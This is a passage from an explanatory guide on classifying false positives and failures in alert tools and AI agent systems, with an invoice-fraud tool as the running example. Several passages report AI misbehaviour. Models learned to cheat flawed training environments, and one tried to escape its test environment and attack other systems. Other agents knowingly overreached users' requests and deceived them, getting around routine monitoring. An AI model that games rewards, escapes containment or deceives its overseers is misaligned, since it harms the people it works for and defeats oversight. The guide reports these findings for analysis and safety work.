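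The invoice company has the same choice. Suppose that 90 of its 160 wrong holds were on unusual invoices that someone had permitted. Its precision is 20% if only the 40 bad invoices count as correct holds, and 65% if the 90 count too. The lower figure is a better guide to how much time staff spend reviewing good invoices, while the higher one better reflects how well the tool detects what it was built to detect. The company can use either, but if it switches without announcing it, the change in labels will look like a large improvement in the tool.

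### Five questions for each entry

Someone still has to choose the label, and people are much better at spotting a false alarm than at identifying its cause. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at one European security centre six real cases from their own workplace and 30 minutes to judge them. The analysts correctly judged whether the alarm was true or false in 60 of 72 decisions (83%), but also gave the correct cause in only 22 (31%).

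In one case, the alert came from software developers' traffic that a firewall rule specifically allowed. Eleven of the 12 analysts recognised it as a false alarm, but only one could explain why. Several said that the six cases lacked information, but nearly all of what they wanted was in the logs or the database of company equipment. Analysts with more experience or confidence did not give better explanations. The analysts who did best compared several fields and checked them against the equipment database.

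The test was small, with twelve people working under time pressure, but a clerk with 200 holds to clear is also in a hurry. If the clerk picks a cause from a menu, the log may fill up with holds that were correctly released but filed under the wrong cause. A fixed series of questions, each answered from a record, relies less on intuition.

1. **Did the event happen?** Compare what the tool reported with the original documents. If the event happened, go to question 4.
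2. **Was the data right?** Look at the records that the tool used, as they stood at the time. If one was wrong or out of date, the class is wrong data.
3. **Did the rule work as written?** If the data was right and the event still didn't happen, the class is faulty logic. This question settles who repairs it. If the rule worked as written, its author has to rewrite it, and if it did not, a software engineer has a bug to find.
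4. **Was the event permitted?** Find the contract, the approval or the person with authority to allow it. If it was permitted, the entry is a benign positive. If it was not, the warning was right, and someone needs to stop the payment.
5. **Is there enough evidence to say?** Name the record that supports the answer. If there isn't one, the class is undetermined.

How a false positive is classified depends on what counts as "the event" in question 1. One of the managers in the Oxford study had a customer who sold furniture called a drop table. DROP TABLE is also a database command that deletes data, and attackers try to slip such commands into websites, a technique called SQL injection. Every sale of the table set off the SQL injection alarm. If the event is the appearance of those two words, the alarm was correct and the sale was permitted. If the event is an SQL injection attempt, none occurred,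 and the data was right but the rule was too crude.

The second reading is more useful because it leads to a repair. A clerk should therefore take the event to be whatever the alert names in plain words, such as "this invoice is a duplicate", and ignore the pattern that the tool matched to detect it. The alert has to name something specific that a clerk can check, such as "bank details differ from those on file". If the alert is only "suspected fraud", no good invoice can pass question 1, because there was no fraud, and the clerk will file every unusual but permitted invoice under faulty logic.

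Many AI tools return only a score. A clerk who sees 0.81 and no reason can't tell which event to look for. The company can partly solve this by having the tool show, with each hold, which fields differ from the supplier's history. Without something like that, many log entries will remain undetermined however careful the clerks are.

Question 4 needs evidence that an outsider couldn't fake. Google Cloud describes an alert on web traffic that contained the name of a security firm the organisation had hired to test its security. The traffic appeared to come from the test, but an attacker who knew the firm's name could have included it too. Similarly, a clerk who wants to confirm a supplier's new bank details should ring the number already on file, because the number on the invoice may belong to a forger.

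### The 160 wrong holds

When the invoice company puts its 160 wrong holds through the five questions, they fall into four classes.

- Ninety were unusual but permitted. In a typical case the tool reported an amount far above the supplier's normal range. The amount was correct, and a manager had approved the order.
- Forty came from outdated supplier records. The tool reported that bank details had changed, but the supplier had notified the company of the change months earlier and nobody had updated the file that the tool reads.
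- Twenty came from faulty logic. The tool reported duplicates because a landlord had billed the same rent two months running. The rule compared the supplier and the amount but ignored the invoice number.
- Ten were undetermined. The buyers confirmed that the invoices were genuine, but the tool had given only a score and nobody could work out what had raised it.

In the ten "undetermined" cases, only the cause is unknown. If staff can't establish whether an invoice is genuine, they should leave it on hold rather than label it "undetermined" and pay it.

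Some entries are harder to place. The £6,200 invoice in the earlier example came from a supplier that had changed banks. If the supplier had told the company beforehand, the fault lies in the records. If the company first learned of the change from the invoice, the tool was right to report it, and the entry belongs with the permitted cases. The clerk has to find out when the supplier gave notice by searching the mailbox once.

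| Class | Holds | Remedy | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual but permitted | 90 | Give the tool access to approved orders, or write a narrow exception | Accounts manager, with the managers who approve orders |
| Outdated supplier records | 40 | Correct the records and the process for updating them | Whoever maintains the supplier file |
| Faulty logic | 20 | Rewrite the rule and replay old cases | The tool's engineers or vendor |
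| Undetermined | 10 | Record what raised each score | Whoever runs the log |

The owners matter because the accounts team, which is affected by all 160 holds, can't fix most of them alone. Without the classes, the team would probably complain to the vendor, who can fix the 20 caused by faulty logic but has never seen the records that cause another 40.

Sorting also shows when changing the threshold is the wrong remedy. In the earlier example, raising the threshold lifted precision from 20% to 25% but let 15 more bad invoices through each week. If the company instead keeps the threshold and corrects the supplier records, the 40 holds caused by old records disappear, and the tool holds 120 good invoices and 40 bad ones. Precision is again 25%, but no extra bad invoices get through. Repairing the faulty logic as well would raise precision to 40 out of 140, or 29%.

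Those figures hold only if every repair works and none of the 40 bad invoices was caught by luck. For instance, a forged invoice might have been held only because the record was out of date, and would get through once the record was corrected. Staff can check for this by replaying the 40 bad invoices against the corrected records.

The 90 permitted cases need the most care, although they are the largest class and the most tempting to remove, because an exception for large orders would also cover a forged invoice for a large amount. Exceptions should be narrow and preferably temporary. In Microsoft Sentinel, exceptions that an analyst creates from an incident expire after 24 hours by default. It may also be reasonable to keep holding some of the 90. If a hold on a £200,000 invoice takes a clerk two minutes, the company may be happy to have somebody check it.

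The undetermined class also needs watching. Yang and colleagues could not explain 24% of their alerts even after working through them with the centre's analysts, so 10 out of 160 is a good result. If the number grows, the tool is probably not recording enough. If it falls to zero in a busy month, clerks may be choosing whichever label closes the entry fastest, which is a risk with any mandatory field.

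### Real warnings closed as false positives

A clerk can also make the opposite mistake and release a forged invoice, thinking it unusual but harmless. The company loses the money, and the log gains an entry that counts as evidence for loosening the tool. If several such entries are classed as permitted, the team may write an exception that lets the next forgery through without review.

In the best-known case, one security team at the retailer Target passed on an alarm in 2013 and another team ignored it. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, the $1.6 million detector that raised the alarm could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. They suggest that staff may have doubted the alarm. They say that most centres avoid automatic responses because false alarms have made them distrust their tools.

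Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) concerns the environments in which the company trains its AI models. An environment sets a model tasks and rewards it for success. In a flawed environment, the model can earn the reward by cheating, or only by cheating, so it learns to cheat. Automated monitors flag suspect environments, and a person decides what to do about each flag. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could vet them.

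In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from opportunities to cheat to broken tasks, and put them back only after repairs. Even so, it found that human reviewers had in some cases (it doesn't say how many) dismissed the monitors' flags as false positives, and flawed environments had stayed in training longer than they should have.

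Dismissals like these can cause harm. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments where models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In simulations, the trained model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It had misbehaved less before this training. Training on 80 bad environments at once is much more extreme than letting a few slip into a large mix, and Anthropic only suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to its security incidents over the summer. But the experiment shows why a reviewer's decision to mark a flag as a false positive needs as much scrutiny as the flag itself.

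In response, Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, and it expects to work with the environments' owners to make the flags more precise. It needs to do both because reviewers who already have too many flags will not cope with stricter rules for closing them unless fewer of the flags are wrong.

### Pressure to close

Reviewers also respond to how their managers judge them. Alahmadi and colleagues note that some security centres assess analysts by how many tickets they close, which puts them under constant pressure. Dismissing an alert is usually the quickest way to close it. In Moosmann and colleagues' study, one of the three weakest performers finished in 18 of the 30 minutes allowed and expressed high confidence without having looked at the detailed fields.

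Pressure can also make reviewers too cautious. Analysts at companies that monitor other firms' networks told the Oxford researchers that they pass on almost anything suspicious because they fear fines or looking incompetent, which leaves their customers to deal with the false alarms. An accounts team would see both patterns if it paid clerks for each hold they cleared and disciplined anyone who released a forgery. Clerks would rush through small invoices and delay large ones.

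Managers could instead count reversed dismissals, which are releases that a later check finds to be wrong. They should use the count to find weak spots in the process rather than to judge clerks, because a second reviewer will be reluctant to record a reversal that counts against a colleague.

### Evidence for a dismissal

AI systems now do some of this sorting, and recent studies report their errors separately for real and false alerts. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an agent on 794 alerts. The agent wrongly dismissed 14 of the 475 real alerts (3%) and wrongly flagged 85 of the 319 false ones as real (27%). Results varied by type of attack. For password-guessing attempts, the agent caught 99.3% of real cases but correctly dismissed only 61.0% of false ones. For misconfigured systems, it caught 94.0% and correctly dismissed 82.7%. False password alerts were therefore the most likely to waste an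 analyst's time, while dismissed misconfiguration alerts are the ones to check twice.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports good results for two general models from 2025. On one dataset, OpenAI's GPT-5 recognised 96% of the real alerts and all of the false ones, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised all of the real alerts and 46 of the 50 false ones. On a second dataset, which had only five real alerts, each model missed one.

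Results were far worse in a 2026 study by Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tested five common ways of organising an agent's work on 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from a simulated attack. The agent started each investigation with a single alert and had to search the surrounding records for evidence. Every version dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts, and the worst dismissed 70%. The underlying model, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025 and is well behind current ones, so these rates are a poor guide to what a new system would miss, though the reasons for the mistakes are more instructive.

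The agents tended to treat an empty search as proof that an alert was harmless. One version dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found records. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong name or time. The habit goes unnoticed because most alerts are harmless. Across all five versions, investigations that found no records ended in 937 correct dismissals and 211 wrong ones. The agents also did no more work before dismissing an alert than before passing it on, although a dismissed alert may never be looked at again.

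A clerk who searches for complaints about a supplier, finds none and releases the invoice makes the same mistake. The remedy is to require positive evidence for a dismissal, such as "order approved by the site manager on 3 March" rather than "no problems found". One analyst in Moosmann and colleagues' study justified a verdict with "action was prevented, it is OK", which doesn't explain why the alarm went off. In the same exercise, three of the 12 analysts dismissed a real alarm about a computer trying to contact an attacker's server.

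Requiring evidence takes time, but a tool can collect much of it. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe an AI assistant they built for a university's security centre, where they spent 14 months working. The assistant gathers records from the centre's systems and sets them out as an analyst would in a manual report. It also takes a screenshot of each page it consults so that the analyst can check it quickly. The analyst still makes the decision. Analysts reused the assistant's output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time. However, reuse measures how convenient the output is, not whether analysts read it before pasting it into their reports.

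### Second review

A second reviewer can catch a wrong dismissal, but Tsegai and colleagues found that the results depend heavily on who does the review. In two of their five versions, the agent checked its own verdict. One corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and the other corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. The first of these two mostly reinterpreted evidence it already had, without looking for more.

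In a system called AIDA, one agent investigates an alert and commits to a verdict. A second agent, which sees the evidence but not the first agent's private reasoning, challenges that verdict. A third agent, the judge, then decides or sends the case back for more evidence. The judge may dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity is harmless or the investigation has been thorough enough. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. The judge corrected 31 wrong verdicts and changed no correct ones. AIDA passed 18.4% of all alerts to people, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the other versions, but 18% of the alerts were real attacks, so it could not have passed on many fewer without missing some.

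The test overstates how well AIDA works, partly because AIDA's designers built it to correct mistakes they had observed on the same alerts. The attacks were also easy to identify, since two detection rules, both for web server errors, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Passing on every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA managed. The gap between self-review and separate review is still large enough to take seriously, and people are probably no better than models at doubting a conclusion they have just reached.

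The invoice company can give the second reviewer the invoice and the evidence but hide the first clerk's conclusion. Checking all 160 releases this way would double the work, so the company could instead check every release that involves new bank details or a large sum, every undetermined case, and a random sample of the rest.

The random part catches mistakes where nobody expects them, but slowly. Suppose, as before, that eight of the 160 releases were wrong. A random 20 would include one of them on average and would miss all eight about one week in three. Over four weeks, the chance of missing every one falls below 2%. When the second reviewer finds a bad invoice, the log entry becomes a true positive, and the clerk's original decision stays alongside it.

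## Building a classification of failures

The invoice company can use its four classes to decide who should repair a wrong hold, but 90 of the 160 wrong holds fall into one class, "unusual but permitted". That class includes both an approved one-off purchase and an annual insurance bill, which need different remedies. None of the classes covers misses. The accounts team can use a published list of failure types or build its own by reading log entries. Most researchers who study AI failures have built their own.

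### From notes to classes

Researchers call this work coding. They assign each case to a class using written definitions, which together make up a codebook. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends starting with no classes. A reviewer reads each record from the first request to the final result, takes open-ended notes, and only then groups the notes into roughly five to ten themes. The author's first list of classes left out the failures that dominated the project's own records, although public taxonomies covered related ones. The third revision of the list came from reading those records. The author concedes that no controlled study shows that the procedure improves an agent system.

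Suppose the accounts team reads its 90 permitted holds this way and finds 50 one-off purchases that a manager had approved, 25 annual bills, and 15 invoices in which a supplier had combined several months' charges. The tool could check one-off purchases against approved orders, and annual bills against the same month last year. Someone could ask the suppliers that combine their charges to bill monthly.

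Each class then needs a definition that sets out what it includes, what it excludes and how to decide borderline cases. For "annual bill", the codebook entry might be: "The supplier charges a similar amount at about the same time each year. If it has billed us only once, use 'one-off purchase'."

The first set of definitions usually has to change as more cases are classified. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 public incidents in which an AI agent failed the people using or encountering it. Two of the researchers wrote a short description of what had gone wrong in each of 200 incidents and grouped the descriptions. They recoded all 200 after every revision of the definitions, which took more than sixteen rounds to settle. The researchers split a class when its incidents differed in what the user could have done, separating, for example,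 users who had no time to stop an agent from users who tried and failed. They merged classes that described the same breakdown from different positions. In a failure log, the equivalent is to split a class if its entries need different fixes and to merge two classes if one fix would deal with both.

A team doesn't need thousands of entries to begin. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs into 11 mid-level categories and 26 detailed labels. Random samples of 50 runs contained every mid-level category but only 81% of the detailed labels, and samples of 2,000 contained 99%. These figures are somewhat optimistic for a team starting from nothing, because they count a label as found if the sample contains one example, and someone without the finished list might not notice that a single odd case deserved its own label. Still, one week of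 the invoice company's wrong holds should be enough to identify the broad classes, though rare ones will keep appearing for months.

### Measuring agreement

Once the definitions exist, two people should apply them to the same entries without seeing each other's answers. Here is an invented result for 100 wrong holds.

| | Clerk B: permitted | Clerk B: outdated records | Clerk B: anything else | Total |
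|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk A: permitted | 50 | 8 | 2 | 60 |
| Clerk A: outdated records | 7 | 17 | 1 | 25 |
| Clerk A: anything else | 3 | 0 | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 60 | 25 | 15 | 100 |

The clerks agree on 50 + 17 + 12 = 79 entries. But they would agree on some entries even if they labelled at random. Each clerk calls 60% of the holds "permitted", so by luck alone both would choose that label for 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of them. Adding 0.25 × 0.25 and 0.15 × 0.15 for the other two labels brings the expected agreement to 44.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining gap the clerks closed:

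kappa = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = (0.79 − 0.445) ÷ (1 − 0.445) = 0.62

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) sets out a widely used scale that labels 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect", though these labels are only conventions.

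The pattern of disagreements is more useful than the score. Of the 21 disagreements here, 15 are between "permitted" and "outdated records". Many of these are probably like the £6,200 invoice, whose class depends on when the supplier gave notice of its new bank details. If a codebook instruction for clerks to check that date settled 12 of the 15, agreement would rise to 91% and kappa to 0.84.

Kappa can be low even when agreement is high if one class dominates. If both clerks put 90% of entries in the same class, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, and 79% agreement would give a kappa of −0.17. It helps to report the percentage agreement as well.

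Published kappas need careful reading because researchers often measure agreement after discussing the cases. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) had two people decide which of 47 software projects were AI agent projects. Their kappa was 0.32. After they discussed their disagreements and tightened the criteria, it rose to 0.83 in a second round. The clearer criteria surely helped, but the first round had covered all 47 projects, so the second included cases the two had already discussed. A team should test its definitions on entries its reviewers haven't seen.

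Small samples can also make agreement between coders look higher than it is. For *Evaluation Blindness*, an engineer at Meta classified 20 incidents from the written definitions, with no examples or discussion, and matched the author on all 20, a kappa of 1.00. By the rule of three, though, the two could still disagree on as many as 15% of cases in the long run.

Two coders can also agree on a wrong label. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) logged 118 failures, mostly over six weeks, by AI agents that maintained a personal archive of documents. One AI model classified the failures, and a second model from the same company classified them again without seeing the first model's labels, with a kappa of 0.65. But the second model read summaries written by the first, so a mistake in a summary could have misled both. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then checked 30 of the final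 entries by hand and found every label correct.

### What to sort by

Classes can answer quite different questions about the same error. Suppose the tool holds a landlord's second rent invoice as a duplicate.

| Basis | Entry for this hold | What it helps a reviewer decide |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The duplicate check | Where to start looking |
| Mechanism | The rule ignores the invoice number | What kind of fix would stop it, and where else the same fault may be |
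| Harm | Rent paid six days late | What to fix first |
| Responsible team | The tool's engineers | Whom to give the job to |

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, classify failures mainly by their location in the system. They collected 150 incidents from systems that combine several AI components, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies, and assigned each to the boundary between components where the failure began. This produced 23 types of failure in five categories: retrieval (38 incidents), generation (31), tools (29), orchestration, or coordinating the steps (28), and integration (24). Two researchers coded every incident independently and reached a kappa of 0.84 after two rounds of reconciling their answers.

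Classifying failures by location is convenient when each component has its own engineers, but it can mislead. Paul and Nandy found that poor retrieval often caused bad answers, because a language model will write something fluent from whatever documents it receives. A team that filed such a failure under the language model, where the bad answer appeared, would try to repair the wrong component.

*The CASE Framework* (2026) comes closer to sorting by responsible team. It gives each incident a single code, based on which safeguard should have prevented it: the design of one agent, the control of several agents working together, human oversight, or operations such as deployment and monitoring. In most organisations, different people look after each safeguard.

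A scale often suits harm better than a list. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each case on overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from staying within the task, through getting around routine security or monitoring, to resisting an active investigation or shutdown. An AI model then ranks the incidents within each tier.

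Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents. Scores like these help an organisation decide how much oversight it needs, but not what to repair, since two incidents with identical scores may have unrelated causes. They also can't show how common such behaviour is. METR picked 18 of the cases from its own tests because they were interesting, took 24 from public documents, nearly all of them Anthropic's, and received the other two from companies anonymously.

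### Several fields instead of one list

A single list of classes often mixes these bases, so coders have to choose between two correct answers. *Evaluation Blindness* includes two incidents in which a model invented legal advice or citations. Both fit its class for hallucination (false statements by a model) by mechanism and its class for legal liability by consequence. The engineer and the author happened to choose the same class, but with separate fields for mechanism and consequence they would not have had to choose.

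The company Tilt reached the same conclusion when classifying its software outages. *Teaching AI to Read the Room* (Anderson, 2026) recounts that Tilt originally had one field for whatever had broken. But a cloud provider's failure can take down one of Tilt's own services, and managers wanted to know both which suppliers caused the most trouble and which internal systems failed most. Tilt now has eight fields, each for one question. It also records the business area separately from the team, because teams reorganise while business areas stay the same.

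Separate fields also let reviewers look for links between them. Shah and colleagues recorded the type of fault, the visible symptom and the root cause of 385 faults in AI agent software, then searched for those that occurred together. Failed login requests, for example, were strongly associated with code that mishandled expired credentials. This association gives an engineer somewhere to look first when a login fails, though it doesn't prove the cause.

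Some fields are easier to fill in consistently than others. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's log, the two models had a kappa of 0.65 for the class of failure but 0.89 for the type of fix, such as a written rule or an automatic check. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reports a similar gap among three people who annotated failed runs of multi-agent systems. Using a version of kappa for more than two coders, it gives 0.62 for the main category and 0.81 for the type of step at which the run went wrong. High agreement on the type of fix is unsurprising, since it is partly a matter of record. Such fields are worth including because they remain reliable when coders disagree about the cause.

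Every extra field takes the clerk time to fill in, however. Tilt had accumulated about 800 incidents in 18 months before it automated its labelling, and most of the fields were empty because nobody wanted to fill in six menus after a late-night outage. The invoice company could ask clerks to choose only the mechanism. The tool can fill in which of its rules fired, the log already records the consequence, and a lookup table can supply the team responsible for each mechanism.

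### Wu's five classes

Wu's study of an automated personal assistant shows the effect of changing the basis of a classification. The assistant ran about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac, such as preparing an evening digest for its owner. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, it had 22 incidents in which something was failing but every automated indicator looked normal.

Wu first classified the incidents by location, meaning the job or file that had failed, but discarded that draft because the same faults kept appearing in unrelated jobs. For instance, 18 places contained copies of the same code that hid error messages. Classifying by location would have led to fixing these one at a time, whereas scanning the whole codebase for the pattern covered every job at once. Wu therefore classified incidents by mechanism, meaning how the error had escaped notice. If two incidents in a row fitted no existing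 class, Wu split a class or added one. The resulting five classes needed no changes for the last nine incidents.

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Platform quirks | 1, plus 6 smaller events | The Mac lacked a standard command, so a protective program reported every tool as unavailable |
| Wrong assumptions | 4 | Code looked for a file in three places, all wrong, and ran without its filter for five days |
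| Swallowed errors | 5 | An alert gave only a generic error code because three layers of software had stripped out the cause, an exhausted quota |
| Fabrication | 4 | A language model turned error messages into a false news story |
| Skipped steps and blind diagnostics | 8 | Nobody added a finished job to the schedule, so it never ran |

Wu regards fabrication as the most dangerous class of failure and as specific to systems built on language models. In Wu's example, a malformed character cut a request short, and the resulting error messages were saved in a store meant for research notes. The model, asked to find themes in the notes, wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face, and the system sent it to the owner as a routine digest. The crucial fix was to send error messages somewhere else. In all four fabrication incidents the model was working normally on contaminated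 input, so a team that classified them as "model errors" might have spent weeks looking for a better model.

For nearly every incident, Wu also separated the trigger, the design flaw that spread the failure and the gap that hid it. Every recurrence followed a repair that dealt only with the trigger. In one case, engineers fixed a missing line of code in one script, and two days later an automated tool introduced the same fault into eight others.

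The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks, but these passed during most of the incidents, and people reading the output caught about 70% of the failures. That share is partly due to how the incidents were selected, since a failure that a test caught at once would not have counted as silent. But the owner also spent half an hour a week reading the output as a user would, and kept finding more failures this way than the automated checks did. Sixty-seven of the checks had run no code for months and passed every time. This was discovered when someone deliberately introduced a fault to test a new check and the check didn't detect it.

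Partway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the checks that existed beforehand could have caught each one. None could have done so fully, and two might have given a partial warning. In 12 of the 15, no check had covered that kind of problem. Wu then assessed whether the checks added afterwards would block the same kind of failure in future, and gave them at least half credit in 13 cases (87%).

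A prevention score of zero is almost inevitable when the sample consists of incidents that got past the checks. The 87% is the operators' own judgement of their repairs, not a count of failures that the new checks later stopped. The idea behind it has some firmer support, because by the end of the study none of the lessons that Wu had turned into an automatic scan of the whole codebase had recurred. But the study lasted only eight weeks, so some scans had little time to fail.

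Wu studied only one system, and its owner was unusually attentive. Claude, the AI model that helped classify the incidents, had also co-written the postmortems and drafted the paper. No independent coders took part, so agreement between coders (kappa) could not be calculated. The five classes are worth trying elsewhere, but their counts are not a guide to what another organisation will find.

### Why published taxonomies don't line up

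The best-known taxonomy is probably MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It divides the failures of AI agents working in groups into 14 types under three headings: faulty system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. Three people independently labelled 15 records, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.88.

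| Taxonomy | Cases | What its classes describe |
|---|---|---|
| Wu | 22 silent failures in one assistant | How the error escaped notice |
| Paul and Nandy | 150 incidents in systems with several AI components | The boundary where the failure began |
| MAST | More than 1,600 records of agent groups attempting tasks | How the group failed at its task |
| Shah and colleagues | 385 reported faults in agent software | The part of the software at fault |
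| Wang and colleagues | 695 public incidents | What broke down between the person and the agent |
| METR | 44 cases of agents knowingly defying users | How serious the behaviour was |

The categories can't be matched up because they describe different aspects of a failure, so several can correctly apply to the same incident. In a case from Paul and Nandy, a scheduled job rebuilt a company's search index with a new model for comparing texts, while the part that handled users' queries kept using the old one. The search returned irrelevant documents, and a language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user complained. Paul and Nandy count this as a retrieval failure. Under Wu's scheme it would probably be a wrong assumption, since the code relied on both halves using the same model. It also fits Wang and colleagues' class for errors that nobody notices before they affect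 people. METR would leave it out because no agent knowingly did anything wrong. MAST concerns agents working together and, as Paul and Nandy point out, doesn't cover retrieval.

The frequencies are also hard to compare because each study drew its cases from a different source. Shah and colleagues used bug trackers, and their largest group (155 faults) concerns infrastructure problems such as incompatible software packages. Journalists seldom report these problems, so they are less likely to appear in the data of Wang and colleagues, who used incidents that reached the public record. The most common problem in that study was an agent doing more than the user had asked (261 of 695).

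Even so, the studies agree on two points. Many failures give no sign that they have happened. These made up 51% of Paul and Nandy's incidents and took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. Failures also tend to arise where components connect. The most common root cause in Shah and colleagues' sample, at 28%, was data in a form that the receiving component didn't expect. Wu found that the components involved in each incident were simple and worked correctly on their own. For an accounts team, that would mean closely checking the points where the invoice tool reads the supplier file or passes a payment to the bank.

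Once the team has built its own classes, it can still use a published taxonomy as a checklist, to see whether the log could record each type of failure listed. It shouldn't expect a perfect fit. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares three case studies with the MAST taxonomy, and one doesn't map cleanly to any single entry.

### Entries that fit two classes or none

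Even careful definitions leave some overlap between categories. One of Wu's monitoring scripts crashed because of a Mac quirk, then stayed down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it. The crash belongs under platform quirks, and the seven-day outage belongs under skipped steps and blind diagnostics.

When a failure fits more than one class, reviewers can check the classes in a fixed order and use the first match. In *Pairing Matters* (2026), reviewers classified 1,100 failed runs by coding agents this way, so each run has exactly one label and the class counts add up to the number of runs. However, cases that fit several classes are all counted under the one highest on the list, so changing the order changes the counts even if the failures are the same.

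The other solution is to allow several labels per incident. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) does this for safety failures in coding assistants because many incidents involved more than one kind of failure. Wang and colleagues also do this, and their twelve counts add up to 1,142 labels for 695 incidents. This preserves more information, but you can't add the shares together. An agent exceeded its request in 38% of incidents and users couldn't tell where information came from in 32%, but the two may cover far less than 70% of incidents because one incident can have both labels.

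The invoice company has to rank its classes by size each week, so it is better off giving each hold one main class, chosen in a fixed order, and recording any other contributing factors in an optional second field.

An entry goes into "other" if its cause is known but fits no class, and into "undetermined" if nobody knows the cause. Coders find it difficult to decide what belongs in "other". In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's log, 18 of the 32 disagreements about class involved it, and it ended up with 14 of the 118 failures, as many as the third-largest named class.

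If "other" grows, the definitions no longer cover what is happening. Wu's rule of acting after two misfits in a row suits a log with 22 entries. At 160 entries a week, two in a row would turn up by chance every two or three weeks even if only 5% of holds fitted no class. A better rule for a busy log is to reread the whole "other" pile once a month and create a class when several entries would need the same fix.

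### Labelling with language models

Classifying 8,300 wrong holds a year would be tedious for the invoice company's staff, but a language model can read them in minutes. MIT already uses one to classify reports from a public database of AI incidents, and in June 2026 it published a pilot study of how well this works. Two experts independently classified ten incidents under five schemes: severity of harm, risk level under the EU's AI Act, cause, broad type of risk and detailed type of risk. After the experts resolved their disagreements, MIT compared eight models' labels with the agreed ones.

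The experts did not agree especially well with one another. MIT measured their agreement with a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and they scored 0.31 on severity of harm and 0.56 on risk level. Several models, without any adjustment, matched or beat the experts' level of agreement on severity, cause and broad type of risk. On risk level, four of the eight models had a negative kappa, which means they agreed with the experts less than chance would predict.

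MIT then asked one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to read the explanations for the wrong risk levels and suggest clearer instructions. With five clarifications added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on all five schemes. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same label 94% of the time when it classified an incident three times. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent, at 69%.

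These results are encouraging but tentative. With ten incidents, one changed label moves a score by ten percentage points on most of the schemes. MIT also tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents it had used to write them, though it plans to hold back a separate set for testing in future. The comparison favours the models, because MIT scored them against answers that two experts had discussed and corrected, but scored each expert against the other's uncorrected first attempt.

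Different models can also attribute the same failure to different causes. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, several models did so for some failures, even though they received the same material and definitions of failure.

Tilt first gave Claude the staff's messages about an outage and asked for a classification, and the model invented labels. It did better when Anderson put the list of permitted labels at the end of the instructions, next to the request, and added a one-line description of each. Without a description, "maintenance" could mean that planned work had broken something or that a neglected server had failed. People need the same descriptions, so a codebook that works for clerks is a good start for a model.

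When someone at Tilt corrects one of the model's labels, the system keeps the correction. But if a person filled in a field before the model first processed the incident, the model overwrites it. Anderson's reason is that people get first classifications wrong too, which is true, but overwriting their labels destroys the evidence of how often they disagree with the model. The invoice company should store both labels. It can then have clerks label a random 100 entries every few months without seeing the model's answers, and calculate kappa between the clerks' labels and the model's, as it would for two clerks.

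### When the definitions change

Suppose the accounts team splits "unusual but permitted" into its three new classes in week nine. A chart of the old class will show a fall from 90 holds a week to none, although the tool is making the same mistakes.

The safest remedy is to relabel the old entries. Wang and colleagues did this after every revision, but only for their working set of 200. Tilt used its model to label all 785 past incidents in 15 batches, and MIT intends to reclassify its whole database with the new model and instructions. An automated labeller's output can change when the model or the instructions change, so the log needs version numbers for both, as it does for the definitions.

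If relabelling everything by hand would take too long, the team can relabel a random sample. Eight weeks of the old class come to about 720 holds. If clerks reclassify 100 of them and find 28 annual bills, the team can estimate that about 25 of the 90 holds each week were annual bills before the change, give or take roughly eight. That is accurate enough to show whether a later fall to five is real.

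The original label should stay in the log beside the new one, with the version of the codebook that each clerk used. Past decisions depended on the old labels. If the team wrote an exception in week six because "permitted" was its largest class, it will need those labels to check whether the exception still makes sense.

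## The weekly review meeting

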